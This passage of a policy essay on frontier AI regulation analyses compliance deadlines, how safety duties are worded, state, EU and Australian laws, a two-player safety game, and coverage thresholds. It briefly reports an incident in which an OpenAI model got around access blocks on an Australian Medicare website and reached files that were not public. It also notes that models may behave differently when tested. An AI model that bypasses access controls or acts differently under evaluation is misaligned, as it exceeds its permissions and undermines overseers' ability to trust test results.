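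A car safety rule from the same period did worse. In 1970 federal regulators required automatic protection, meaning airbags, for front-seat occupants by July 1973. General Motors tried airbags in 1,000 cars and ordered 100,000 sensor systems, but sold only about 10,000 airbag-equipped cars between 1974 and 1976. Ford held back and chose a cheaper device, which regulators had accepted in 1971, that stopped the car from starting until people buckled their seat belts. General Motors then gave up on airbags and joined the opposition to the rule. Ford lost much less money by waiting than General Motors did by preparing early. Airbags became standard equipment on one company's domestic cars only in 1988.

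The economists Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to who could grant delays. The safety regulator could postpone its own deadline, while the EPA needed Congress to grant any delay beyond a short suspension, so carmakers had more reason to believe the EPA's deadline. Lee and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete because it ignores how hard each technology was to develop. They counted patents from 1968 to 1998 and found 2,108 for emission control and 6,357 for safety. Both kinds rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s, when regulatory pressure eased, and rose again in the 1990s. This pattern is consistent with companies doing research when they expect a rule to bind. It is weaker evidence that such rules succeed, because patenting also surged with the airbag rule, which still failed to put airbags in cars on time.

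Some targets are too ambitious. California had to relax its 1990 rule on zero-emission vehicles when carmakers could not build compliant cars at a reasonable price, which the National Academies describe as overreach. Requiring an experiment or pilot first helps to separate achievable targets from overly ambitious ones. Filters to block help with chemical weapons already exist, so a rule could reasonably force developers to extend them to other dangers. Nobody has piloted a method for proving that a model's yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 5,000, so a deadline for one would probably slip.

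### Positive train control

In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A month later Congress required railroads to install positive train control by 31 December 2015. The system tracks trains by radio and brakes them automatically if the operator misses a signal or goes too fast.

The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, estimated that the measure would cost $13.2 billion over 20 years and produce $674 million in safety benefits, a ratio of almost 20 to 1. These totals give less weight to later years, using a discount rate of 3% a year. At 7%, they are $9.5 billion and $440 million, according to the Government Accountability Office. The benefits are small because train accidents killed only about 10 people a year from 2003 to 2012, and the system does not prevent trespasser deaths or collisions at road crossings,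 which account for 95% of deaths on the railroads. The regulator acknowledged in the Federal Register (2010) that Congress had decided on the system "despite the implementation costs".

GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) explains why most railroads would miss the deadline even with seven years to prepare. The system needed more than 20 major components, many of which did not exist when the law passed. By the end of 2012, the railroads had spent $2.8 billion and installed about a third of the trackside units, but had fully equipped less than 1% of the locomotives. Of the four largest freight railroads, only BNSF expected to finish on time, partly because it had worked on the technology before the law required it.

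Government agencies caused some of the delay. The railroad regulator took nearly 18 months to approve the railroads' development plans. It then expected to need six to nine months to review each final safety plan, and it had ten specialists and a supervisor to review plans from 37 railroads. If all the plans arrived together and each specialist reviewed one at a time, the reviews would take two to three years. The Federal Communications Commission also asked the railroads to stop building radio towers while it worked out how to review the towers' environmental effects.

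The deadline also led almost all the railroads to add the new system on top of their existing signals, because that was the most feasible way to finish by 2015. A standalone system could have replaced the signals and might have made operations more efficient. Some railroads took locomotives out of service twice, to begin installation and again when the software was ready, which cost more than doing the work once. A short lead time can thus raise the cost of a measure and lock in an inferior version of it.

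In October 2015, two months before the deadline, Congress postponed it. Several railroads had warned that they would otherwise stop carrying passengers and some dangerous chemicals on lines without the system. The new deadline was the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had reached certain milestones. In December 2017, after the original deadline, an Amtrak train in Washington state took a curve at 78 miles an hour, where the limit was 30, and three passengers died. The system was not yet operating on that line. In December 2020 the regulator announced that the system was operating on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of track that required it.

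The full emission limits and positive train control both eventually arrived, each about five years late. A delay like that is harder to accept for AI, since the models a rule was written for might be obsolete within five years. If the example measure were five years late, society would forgo $250 million in prevented harm, net of running costs. For train control, a delay may well have saved money overall, because the system cost so much more than it was worth. A government therefore has to decide whether a measure is worth its cost before it considers the date.

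### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act scheduled duties on most high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to start on 2 August 2026, and duties on AI built into products, such as medical devices, to start a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Its consultations had found that national governments were late in naming the authorities and testing bodies that would check compliance, and that the technical standards explaining how to comply did not yet exist. The Commission argued that without them, compliance would cost more and innovation would slow.

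The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the missing tools became available. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the duties would have begun six months after the Commission decided that adequate support existed, or twelve months after for AI in products. If no decision came, they would have begun on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

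Businesses disagreed about this design. A European Parliament research briefing of March 2026 reports that SME United, which represents small companies, wanted the start to depend on the standards, while the technology trade group CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. Telecommunications companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready. In May the EU institutions agreed to fix the two final dates as the start dates, according to Pinsent Masons.

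Consumer and civil society groups objected to the delay. Critics also pointed out that governments had helped cause the problem. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing companies, told Euronews (*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025) that many member states had missed their August 2025 deadline to designate authorities, and that the testing bodies could not begin work until the states had done so.

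The case for some delay is fairly strong, because companies cannot have products certified until there is a body to certify them, but the case for this particular delay is weaker. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million, but that figure leaves out any harm the duties would have prevented in the meantime. Its claim that it had no options to compare is also hard to accept, because it could have compared a six-month delay with a two-year one.

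Companies remained uncertain until almost the last moment because the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the original date (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). A company that had prepared for August had already spent money that a less diligent rival could put off spending, and both will remember this when the next deadline approaches. Some also hoped to use the delay to reopen the law. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, argued in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that legislators should first remove the time pressure and then reconsider where the Act needed improvement.

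Frontier developers have less reason to expect a reprieve, because the EU left their duties as providers of general-purpose models on schedule.

### Illinois and California

Illinois chose phased dates for its frontier AI law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, large developers must keep a disclosure statement on file with the state from 1 January 2027, and must follow a published safety framework and hire independent auditors from 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that has 90 days to arrange its audit, whereas existing developers received 18 months. But the law defines "large" by the previous calendar year's revenue, so a growing company can anticipate the duty.

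California's schedule puts much of the early work on the state. Under a law signed on 9 September 2026, only registered auditors may audit compliance with the state's AI rules from 1 January 2029. On 18 September 2026, the governor ordered officials to move some of their own deadlines forward by about a year. They must publish the criteria for a higher, state-approved tier of auditors by 1 May 2027 and open the register during 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the date for the register.

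If California keeps to this timetable, auditors will have at least a year after the register opens before they must be on it. The EU instead set a fixed date for companies without being certain that governments would be ready for them. Illinois could still have a similar problem, because its law requires auditors with proven expertise in frontier models, and few people may have that expertise by 2028.

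### Four kinds of schedule

A longer lead time allows more preparation but delays protection. For the example measure, each extra month costs society about $4.2 million, which is the $8.3 million in harm the measure would have prevented minus the $4.2 million saved in running costs. In the two-period example, hurried research costs $20 million more than timely research, so avoiding that expense would justify at most about five extra months.

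| Schedule | Reason to prepare | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed date | Everyone knows when the duty starts | An unprepared industry may win a postponement |
| Phased dates | Each date that the government keeps makes the next more believable | Companies may do only the easy early steps |
| Date tied to a published standard | Companies know what to build before the duty starts | Nobody knows when the standard will appear, and companies may slow it down |
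| Duty triggered by a measured capability | The duty approaches as the model becomes more dangerous | Weak testing can postpone it |

A fixed date works best when the technology exists and the government will plausibly enforce the rule. The positive train control mandate met neither condition. Everyone knew that punishing the railroads would have meant stopping trains, so enforcement was implausible.

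Phased deadlines help a government show that it will keep the later ones. Suppose a developer thinks the government is equally likely to be firm, with a 20% chance of postponing any deadline, or weak, with an 80% chance. The developer then puts the chance that the main deadline will slip at 50%, the threshold in the two-period example. If the government keeps an early deadline that is easy to meet, the developer should raise its estimate that the government is firm to 80%. The chance of a slip then falls to 32%, and the developer prepares. If the government postpones the early deadline, the chance rises to 68% and the developer waits. Illinois has an early deadline of this kind in January 2027, but filing a disclosure statement is so easy that enforcing it may not show much about whether the state will keep the deadline for audits.

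Tying the start date to a standard spares companies from guessing what compliance means. But it has the same weakness as the old California approach to car pollution, because those who would bear the cost can influence when the duty starts. Industry experts help write European technical standards, and a company that gains from delay has little reason to speed up the work. A final date limits the delay. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties for most high-risk uses would have begun in December 2027 at the latest, so a decision on standards would have changed the start date only if it came before June 2027.

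A **capability trigger** starts a duty when a model reaches a stated level on a test, such as completing a certain kind of cyberattack without help. It suits AI because nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear. A fixed date may arrive years too late, or impose costs on models that are still harmless. However, if the duty starts only once the model is already dangerous, the developer has no time to prepare. The trigger therefore has to be lower than the level that causes concern:

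trigger level = dangerous level − (monthly progress × months needed to prepare)

If a score of 80 is dangerous, scores rise by 5 points a month and the precaution takes six months to build, the trigger should be 50. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the same trigger leaves only three months. A regulator could set the trigger lower for safety, but the duty would then apply to more models that never become dangerous.

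Capability triggers also give developers a reason to score badly. This incentive is useful if it leads a developer to remove the dangerous ability, but harmful if the developer just tests less thoroughly. Since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, a low score may be misleading even when the developer is honest. A backup date, or a trigger based on the computing power used in training, would prevent a poor test from postponing the duty forever.

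These schedules work better together. Isolating agents during tests requires little new research, so it can have an early fixed date. A precaution that depends on unfinished standards can take effect when they are finished or on a final date, whichever comes first. A costly precaution against an ability that no model yet has can wait for a capability trigger.

### Extensions, reviews and expiry

Even a good schedule will sometimes prove wrong, and the evidence from cars and trains conflicts on who should be able to change it. GAO recommended that Congress let the railroad regulator extend the deadline case by case, because railroads were at different stages and a single new date might fail too. Gerard and Lave's account of airbags suggests that a regulator with this power will face constant pressure to use it. One railroad objected that extensions for some companies would unfairly penalize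 those that met the deadline.

Charging for extensions would ease the conflict. In the two-period example, a developer that waits pays nothing if the deadline slips. If it had to pay $60 million for the extension, the same amount timely research would have cost, it would gain nothing by waiting, no matter how likely a postponement was. A developer that had prepared would not be charged. The regulator could waive the charge when the government had caused the delay, for example by failing to approve a testing body.

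A **review clause** requires officials to reconsider a rule at a set time, but the rule stays in force unless someone changes it. An **expiry clause**, or sunset clause, ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Both can correct mistakes, but an expiry clause discourages research more. Suppose an outside company could develop the example measure for $60 million and earn $20 million a year by selling it to developers. The company would need three years of sales to recover its investment, so if the rule might expire after two, there could be nobody willing to develop the measure.

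Lee and colleagues describe how car companies agreed in the 1990s to meet national emission limits stricter than the law required, partly because the EPA promised them stable rules that matched California's more closely. Frontier developers might accept a stricter duty in return for similar terms, particularly if the alternative is a different deadline in every state.

For AI, a government could keep a required safety result in force indefinitely but let the prescribed methods for achieving it expire. For example, the duty to block help with chemical weapons would continue, but any list of approved filters would lapse after a year or two unless the regulator renewed it. Developers would know they had to solve the problem, but they would not have to keep paying for the first solution after a cheaper one appeared. Letting the whole duty expire makes more sense for a disclosure rule, which needs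 less research and which a legislature may want only until it has learned enough to write a better one.

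## Writing the duty and deciding whom it binds

The wording of a safety duty affects how soon the duty goes out of date, how much a regulator has to know, and how easily a developer can comply without making its model any safer.

### Four wordings for one filter

A legislature can name the measure it wants, set a result, require a plan for managing the risk, or require disclosure. For a filter against chemical weapons, the four duties might read:

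- Named measure: "The developer must run a separate program that checks every request and every answer and blocks instructions for making chemical weapons."
- Result: "In the regulator's tests, no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts to obtain such instructions may succeed."
- Plan: "The developer must assess the risk that its model will help someone make a chemical weapon, write a plan for managing that risk, and follow the plan."
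- Disclosure: "The developer must publish whether it blocks such instructions and how its safeguards performed in tests."

A named measure is easy to inspect, because the program is either running or not. But the regulator has to know which precaution works best and keep that knowledge current, or the rule may lock in an outdated design, such as Anthropic's first filters. A developer can also comply with a filter set to block almost nothing, and has an incentive to do so because such a filter annoys fewer customers.

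When the duty is to achieve a result, the developer can use any method, but the regulator needs a reliable test. If every attempt to get past the developer's filter had the same chance of success, testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 succeed. Real attackers learn from each other and try new methods, so 3,000 failed attempts would be weaker evidence in practice. A developer that knows the test questions can train its filter to block those questions and little else, so the regulator has to keep them secret and change them often.

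A plan uses what the developer knows about its own model, but the regulator still has to know enough to tell a good plan from a bad one, since a developer can write a long document that describes what it already does. Twelve companies published voluntary plans in 2025, but their implementation "can be mixed", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). That year the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of the seven companies it graded reported substantive testing for abilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. A legal duty might produce better plans, because nobody could punish those companies for ignoring theirs.

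A disclosure duty requires the least work from a regulator, which only has to check that what the developer publishes is true. A developer without a filter can comply by saying that it has none, so disclosure improves safety only if customers, investors, journalists or legislators react to it.

| Duty | What the regulator must know | How a developer can comply without adding safety |
|---|---|---|
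| Named measure | Which precaution works, now and next year | Install it and make it ineffective |
| Result | How to test for the result | Prepare for the test alone |
| Plan | What a good plan looks like | Write down existing practice |
| Disclosure | Whether the statement is true | Admit to doing nothing |

The wording of a duty can determine whether a developer that cares only about profit adopts the example measure, which would lose it $35 million a year. If the duty is to take the measure, or to reach a result that requires it, the developer will adopt it if it expects to lose more than $35 million a year by disobeying. If the duty is to disclose, the developer will adopt the measure only if admitting that it hasn't would cost it that much through lost sales and public anger.

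A duty to write and follow a plan can discourage developers from committing to safety measures. If the law penalizes a developer for breaking its plan but not for writing a weak one, the developer can avoid the example measure's cost of $50 million a year by leaving it out of the plan. The legislature can prevent this by setting a standard for the plan, such as requiring it to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator then has to judge what is practicable, which takes more expertise than checking whether a developer followed its plan.

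### The three state laws

California's SB 53 mainly requires plans and disclosure. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), large developers must write, implement and publish a framework that explains how they use national and international standards, assess whether a risk is too high, and reduce it. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a summary of its abilities, limitations and safety assessment results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

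The law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and penalizes those that don't, but it doesn't name a precaution or set a maximum risk. A developer must therefore run a chemical weapons filter if it promised one in its framework, but not if it wrote there that the filter is unnecessary. This follows from the "trust but verify" approach that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

Lobbying also weakened the law, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). A duty to hire an outside evaluator was added to the bill in July 2025 but left out of the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*. That report, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, compares nine state, international and industry frameworks. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers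 to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that requirement. However, the governor's order of September 2026 contemplates a "kill switch" that the government would verify, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

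New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have imposed a duty to reach a result, by barring the release of models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final version is much closer to California's law, and CSIS describes both as requiring developers to disclose basic precautions against catastrophe. New York also dropped protections for employees who report violations, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity because such protections cost little.

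Illinois's SB 315 makes a developer's promises harder to abandon. According to the National Law Review, a large developer must "develop, implement, comply with, and publicly post" a framework that covers, among other things, how it approves releases, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. It must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. A developer could still lawfully stop running a promised filter, but only if it explained the change publicly and honestly. The yearly audits can show that a developer has broken its framework, but the Act sets no fixed level of risk for auditors to judge the framework by.

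*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, defends this general approach. It compares the three states and finds that all of them built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That argument is strong against a statute that names a filter but weaker against one that requires a result, which leaves developers free to change their methods.

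California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. They define a catastrophe as about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so their laws would not cover a fraud that cost its victims $10 million, however many people it affected.

### Europe and Australia

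The EU's AI Act goes further because it requires developers to reduce risk. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act doesn't specify how far they must reduce the risks, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a weak filter is enough.

A voluntary code of practice spells out how companies can meet the Act's duties. Companies that sign it set in advance the level of risk they will accept and commit to applying that limit when deciding whether to proceed with a model. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find qualified people. Industry representatives complained that this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who led the group that drafted the code's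 measures for reducing risk, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that they do.

This arrangement sets a broad required result in the statute and leaves the methods to a document that is easier to revise. It also covers more kinds of harm than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. But developers help decide how much risk is acceptable, so the duty to mitigate will be strict only if the AI Office is willing to reject their judgments.

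Australia announced its own plan on 10 November 2026. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by an Australian law firm, lists six proposed duties. Frontier companies operating in the country would have to:

1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models;
3. allow independent evaluation;
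4. notify the government rapidly of incidents;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

The first two duties would require developers to address the danger itself, although "manage" could mean anything from reducing a risk to recording it. The next three would mostly give outsiders information. The sixth would let the government tighten the others without a new statute. There is no draft bill yet, and the government has not said which companies it would cover, when the duties would start or how large the penalties would be. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) adds that nobody has published an estimate of the cost.

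The notification duty responds to an incident on 18 June, when an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a Medicare statistics website and reached files that were not public. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The prime minister said the model obtained no personal details.

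A government review of the incident also suggested a new crime, separate from the six duties. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit this crime if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to prevent the harm. The legislature would not have to choose a filter or a test score. Developers would learn what counts as reasonable only from prosecutions, unless the government also published guidance.

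| Law | Must the developer reduce risk? | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only as far as its own framework promises | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | Mostly a duty to describe its precautions | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only as far as its own framework promises, with yearly audits | The developer |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the Act sets no level | The developer at first, subject to the AI Office |
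| Australian proposal | Probably, depending on what "manage" comes to mean | Not yet decided |

### Developers, or the businesses that use their models?

These duties fall almost entirely on the companies that train the models. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing the risks in the industries that use AI is just as important, and that developers can't and shouldn't have to do it alone. A hospital knows which patients a chatbot advises, and a bank can limit what an AI agent may do with its accounts, but neither can stop a thief from copying the developer's weights.

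However, regulating only the businesses can make their products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen in a two-player game. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either player or both.

The players act in a fixed order:

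1. The regulator announces the floors.
2. The players agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the model to some level of safety, β₀.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level, β₁, or leaves it where it is.

If either player withdraws, both get nothing. In the simplest version, customers pay only for safety, so the revenue equals β₁, and each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the generalist receives a share δ of the revenue, the profits are:

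generalist: δβ₁ − β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose the players divide the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because beyond that point more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The specialist adds this amount whatever the generalist has done. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each player earns about 0.19.

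Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4. The product is already at 0.5, but the rule lowers its safety to 0.4 because the generalist can now contribute nothing. The specialist will still raise safety from 0 to 0.4, because it earns 0.04 that way and nothing if it withdraws. The generalist collects 0.2 without spending anything, slightly more than it earned before. Without the rule, the generalist would have earned less by doing this, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and the generalist's revenue would have fallen to 0.125.

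With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in this way. Laufer and colleagues use a floor of 0.49 in their example, and they prove that whenever both players receive some of the revenue, some floor just below the unregulated level backfires. The range of harmful floors is wider when the generalist receives a larger share.

Their formulas give the following results for other rules, again with an equal split:

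| Floors | Generalist's safety | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Generalist 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Generalist 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict safety floor for the specialist alone raises safety, but the generalist takes all the profit, and any unexpected cost would drive the specialist out. A floor for the generalist alone raises safety less and costs the generalist a third of its profit. With floors for both, safety doubles and each earns a third more than without regulation.

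Each player would like this last outcome but can't trust the other to deliver it. If the generalist reached 0.5 voluntarily, the specialist could promise to continue to 1 but stop at 0.75. The specialist would then earn 0.31 instead of 0.25, and the generalist would be left with 0.13. Regulation makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

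They then let the players invest in performance as well as safety, and solved 49,686 versions of the game with different floors and revenue shares. Weak floors aimed mainly at the specialist again reduced safety, and similarly strict floors for both players again left both better off. In an illustration with three specialists, a floor for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe, and adding a floor for the generalist prevented this.

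Tsoy's model of one provider and several competing businesses shows no backfiring, partly because the businesses already make up for any safety work the provider leaves undone. A floor below their own target therefore gives the provider no new reason to neglect safety. The timing of the bargain also matters, because Tsoy's provider trains its model before it negotiates fees. If it neglects safety, the businesses face higher costs and pay it less. In the other model, the generalist has already secured its share of the revenue, and the specialist bears the whole cost of making up the difference.

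Nobody has measured which description fits the AI market better. A regulator can avoid the risk by setting a minimum standard for the developer whenever it sets one for businesses that is slightly below what they already achieve.

Both models concern safety that customers pay for, so they are a limited guide to unrewarded measures. If customers in the two-player game paid only a tenth as much for safety, the unregulated level would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, leaving little voluntary safety for a weak floor to displace. But floors of 0.5 and 1 would then cost both players more than they earned, and they would abandon the product. Some product safety rules would benefit developers, but a government should not therefore expect them to welcome a duty to prevent harm to strangers.

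The argument for placing duties on both players is then practical, since each controls different precautions. Among the laws above, the EU's AI Act comes closest to doing this because it also regulates high-risk uses such as recruitment. Its duties for those uses do not begin until December 2027, so for now the EU's main safety duties, like those of the American states, fall on developers.

### Thresholds

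The three state laws identify the companies they cover by computing power and revenue. In California, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models, report incidents and set up a way for employees to raise concerns, and large ones must also have a safety framework.

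The revenue test spares small companies a cost that would take a much larger share of their revenue. If a framework and its paperwork cost $1 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and 10% for one with sales of $10 million. A duty to take the example measure would cost far more, at $50 million. That is 10% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and less than 0.1% for a developer with Anthropic's reported $65 billion.

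Critics of regulation argue that fixed costs like these protect established companies. In *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, Pethokoukis makes this argument about the federal government's informal security reviews, which can delay a model's release without much explanation. He calls this a "dicey situation" for a wealthy developer and an impossible one for a startup that publishes its weights. The criticism is fair for any review that applies to everyone, but it is much weaker against the state laws, which exempt nearly all startups from their most expensive duties.

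Established companies can also benefit when a rule copies what they already do. Complying costs them almost nothing, while a new competitor has to build the whole system as soon as it crosses the threshold. CSIS found that the state measures that became law were the modest ones that mirror existing industry practice, and that the same few companies advised on nearly all the frameworks. This advantage might be worth accepting if the practice prevents enough harm, but it is a reason to ask whether each requirement improves safety or only resembles what the largest companies do.

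A sharp threshold can discourage companies from growing past it. A company with $490 million in sales would be unlikely to turn customers away to avoid $1 million of paperwork, but it might if reaching $500 million triggered a duty that cost $50 million. Increasing the duty in stages as sales rise from, say, $250 million to $1 billion would reduce that incentive.

However, a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. If a company with no revenue built a model that could cause the $100 billion harm, the example measure would still prevent $100 million of expected harm for $50 million. Exempting the company would cost society a net $50 million a year, but applying the requirement might put it out of business. A well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything could be in this position, and California's requirement for a safety framework would not cover it, no matter how much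 computing it used.

The computing test misses other models. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. The EU applies its strictest general-purpose duties from 10^25, so it would have covered all of them. The state laws would have covered only the three above 10^26, which came from xAI and OpenAI. These counts depend on outside estimates because many developers do not publish how much computing they use, so the number above 10^26 may be larger.

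Cheap but capable models are the hardest for a law to cover. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, reportedly cost only $6 million, although the experiments that led to it cost much more. To address this, an early version of New York's bill covered distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, if they used at least $5 million of computing. Legislators later removed this provision. A bill in Michigan would instead cover a developer that spends more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all its models within 12 months. That would cover a cheap model from a large research program without covering every startup.

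When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The EU deals with this by letting the AI Office designate a model below the threshold. A draft of SB 53 would have had the attorney general report such dangers to the legislature, which would then have needed to pass another law to cover the developers responsible. Legislators dropped the reporting provision from the bill.

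An earlier paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop frontier models instead of the models, much as governments regulate banks and insurers. Such a rule wouldn't depend on one technical measure that may soon be out of date, and it could cover training and internal use as well as releases. But it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. A government could combine the two approaches by placing general duties on large developers and letting a regulator designate others whose models show a dangerous ability in tests.

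### Rivals that the rule does not reach

A developer can't escape these laws just by moving its headquarters; it would also have to give up its customers in the places they cover. Illinois, for example, requires a disclosure statement from any large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The EU's duties likewise apply to models on the European market, wherever their developers are based.

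Australia is using this lever openly. *From Principles to Power Points* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that its prime minister announced in July 2026 that access to the Australian market would come with conditions. How well this works depends on how much the market is worth to the developer. If a country requires the example measure, which costs the developer $35 million a year, and the developer makes only $20 million a year in profit there, it will leave. If three such countries impose the same requirement and accept the same evidence of compliance, the developer would lose $60 million by leaving, so it will adopt the measure and stay.

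A developer can also limit some precautions to users in one country, though it can't limit the security of its model weights this way. For example, it could filter requests only from Australian users, which would do little to protect Australians from an attacker abroad. To protect its people from attacks through foreign accounts, a government has to make market access depend on precautions that the developer takes everywhere.

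A government can't use market access to influence a developer that does no business in the country. OpenAI's model entered the Medicare website during training, before anyone could have bought it. Australia has some leverage over OpenAI, which has customers there and is involved in building a large data center outside Sydney. Australia would have had much less leverage over a foreign laboratory that did no business there, though that laboratory's agent could have reached the same website.

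Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are even harder to regulate. Requiring a filter on the developer's own computers would be pointless for these models. A law that requires a result could prevent their release until the developer found a safeguard that users couldn't remove. If a developer abroad ignores the law, people can still download the model. Pethokoukis favors targeted rules on what government systems and major American platforms may use or distribute. These would reduce ordinary use of risky models, but a determined attacker could get the weights elsewhere.

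A rule is worth less when attackers can substitute unregulated models. In the example, the measure prevents $100 million of expected harm a year if attackers have no alternative. If unregulated models allow half of that harm anyway, the measure prevents $50 million and only just covers its cost. If they allow more, it costs more than it prevents. The measure is therefore worth more when unregulated models are further behind regulated ones. If they take a year to match a dangerous ability, the measure can prevent the full $100 million in that year and give defenders time to repair weak systems. A duty tied to that ability may need review after the year ends.

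### State laws and federal preemption

American developers also face different rules in different states. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that state legislatures passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025 and were considering more than 1,500 bills in 2026. President Trump argued in his December 2025 executive order that 50 different regimes would make compliance harder, especially for startups, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. Federal preemption, in which an act of Congress overrides state laws on the same subject, would replace these rules with a single set.

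These counts are weak evidence about frontier safety, because the 276 enacted bills that the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* examines include budgets for AI research and bans on using AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Only California, New York and Illinois have broad frontier laws. Connecticut has a narrower one on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The three broad laws exempt most startups from their main duties, so the concern about startups applies better to other AI rules, such as those on hiring and lending.

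A large developer can also meet the differing duties by following the strictest version of each. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, for example, it also satisfies California's 15-day limit. This keeps costs down as long as no state forbids what another requires.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, objects to this outcome in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, arguing that one or two large states would in effect set the rule for the whole country. This objection is stronger than the one about the number of bills because it concerns who has the authority to decide. Illinois voters did not choose California's legislators, and a developer's customers in Texas may pay for precautions that Texas never required. But those customers' neighbors also benefit if the precautions prevent an attack that crosses state lines.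 The risk of such harm is a good reason for a national rule, but it does not justify a weak one.

The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. The December order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with laws it considers onerous. In 2025, Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. In March 2026, the White House recommended a light national framework that would override state laws.

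The federal government has restricted particular models without a frontier safety statute. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. This approach lets officials act quickly, but developers can't tell in advance which precautions will satisfy them and so have little basis for planning a filter or a security program. Ramzanali and Lenhart instead want Congress to create an expert agency with rules on safety testing and transparency.

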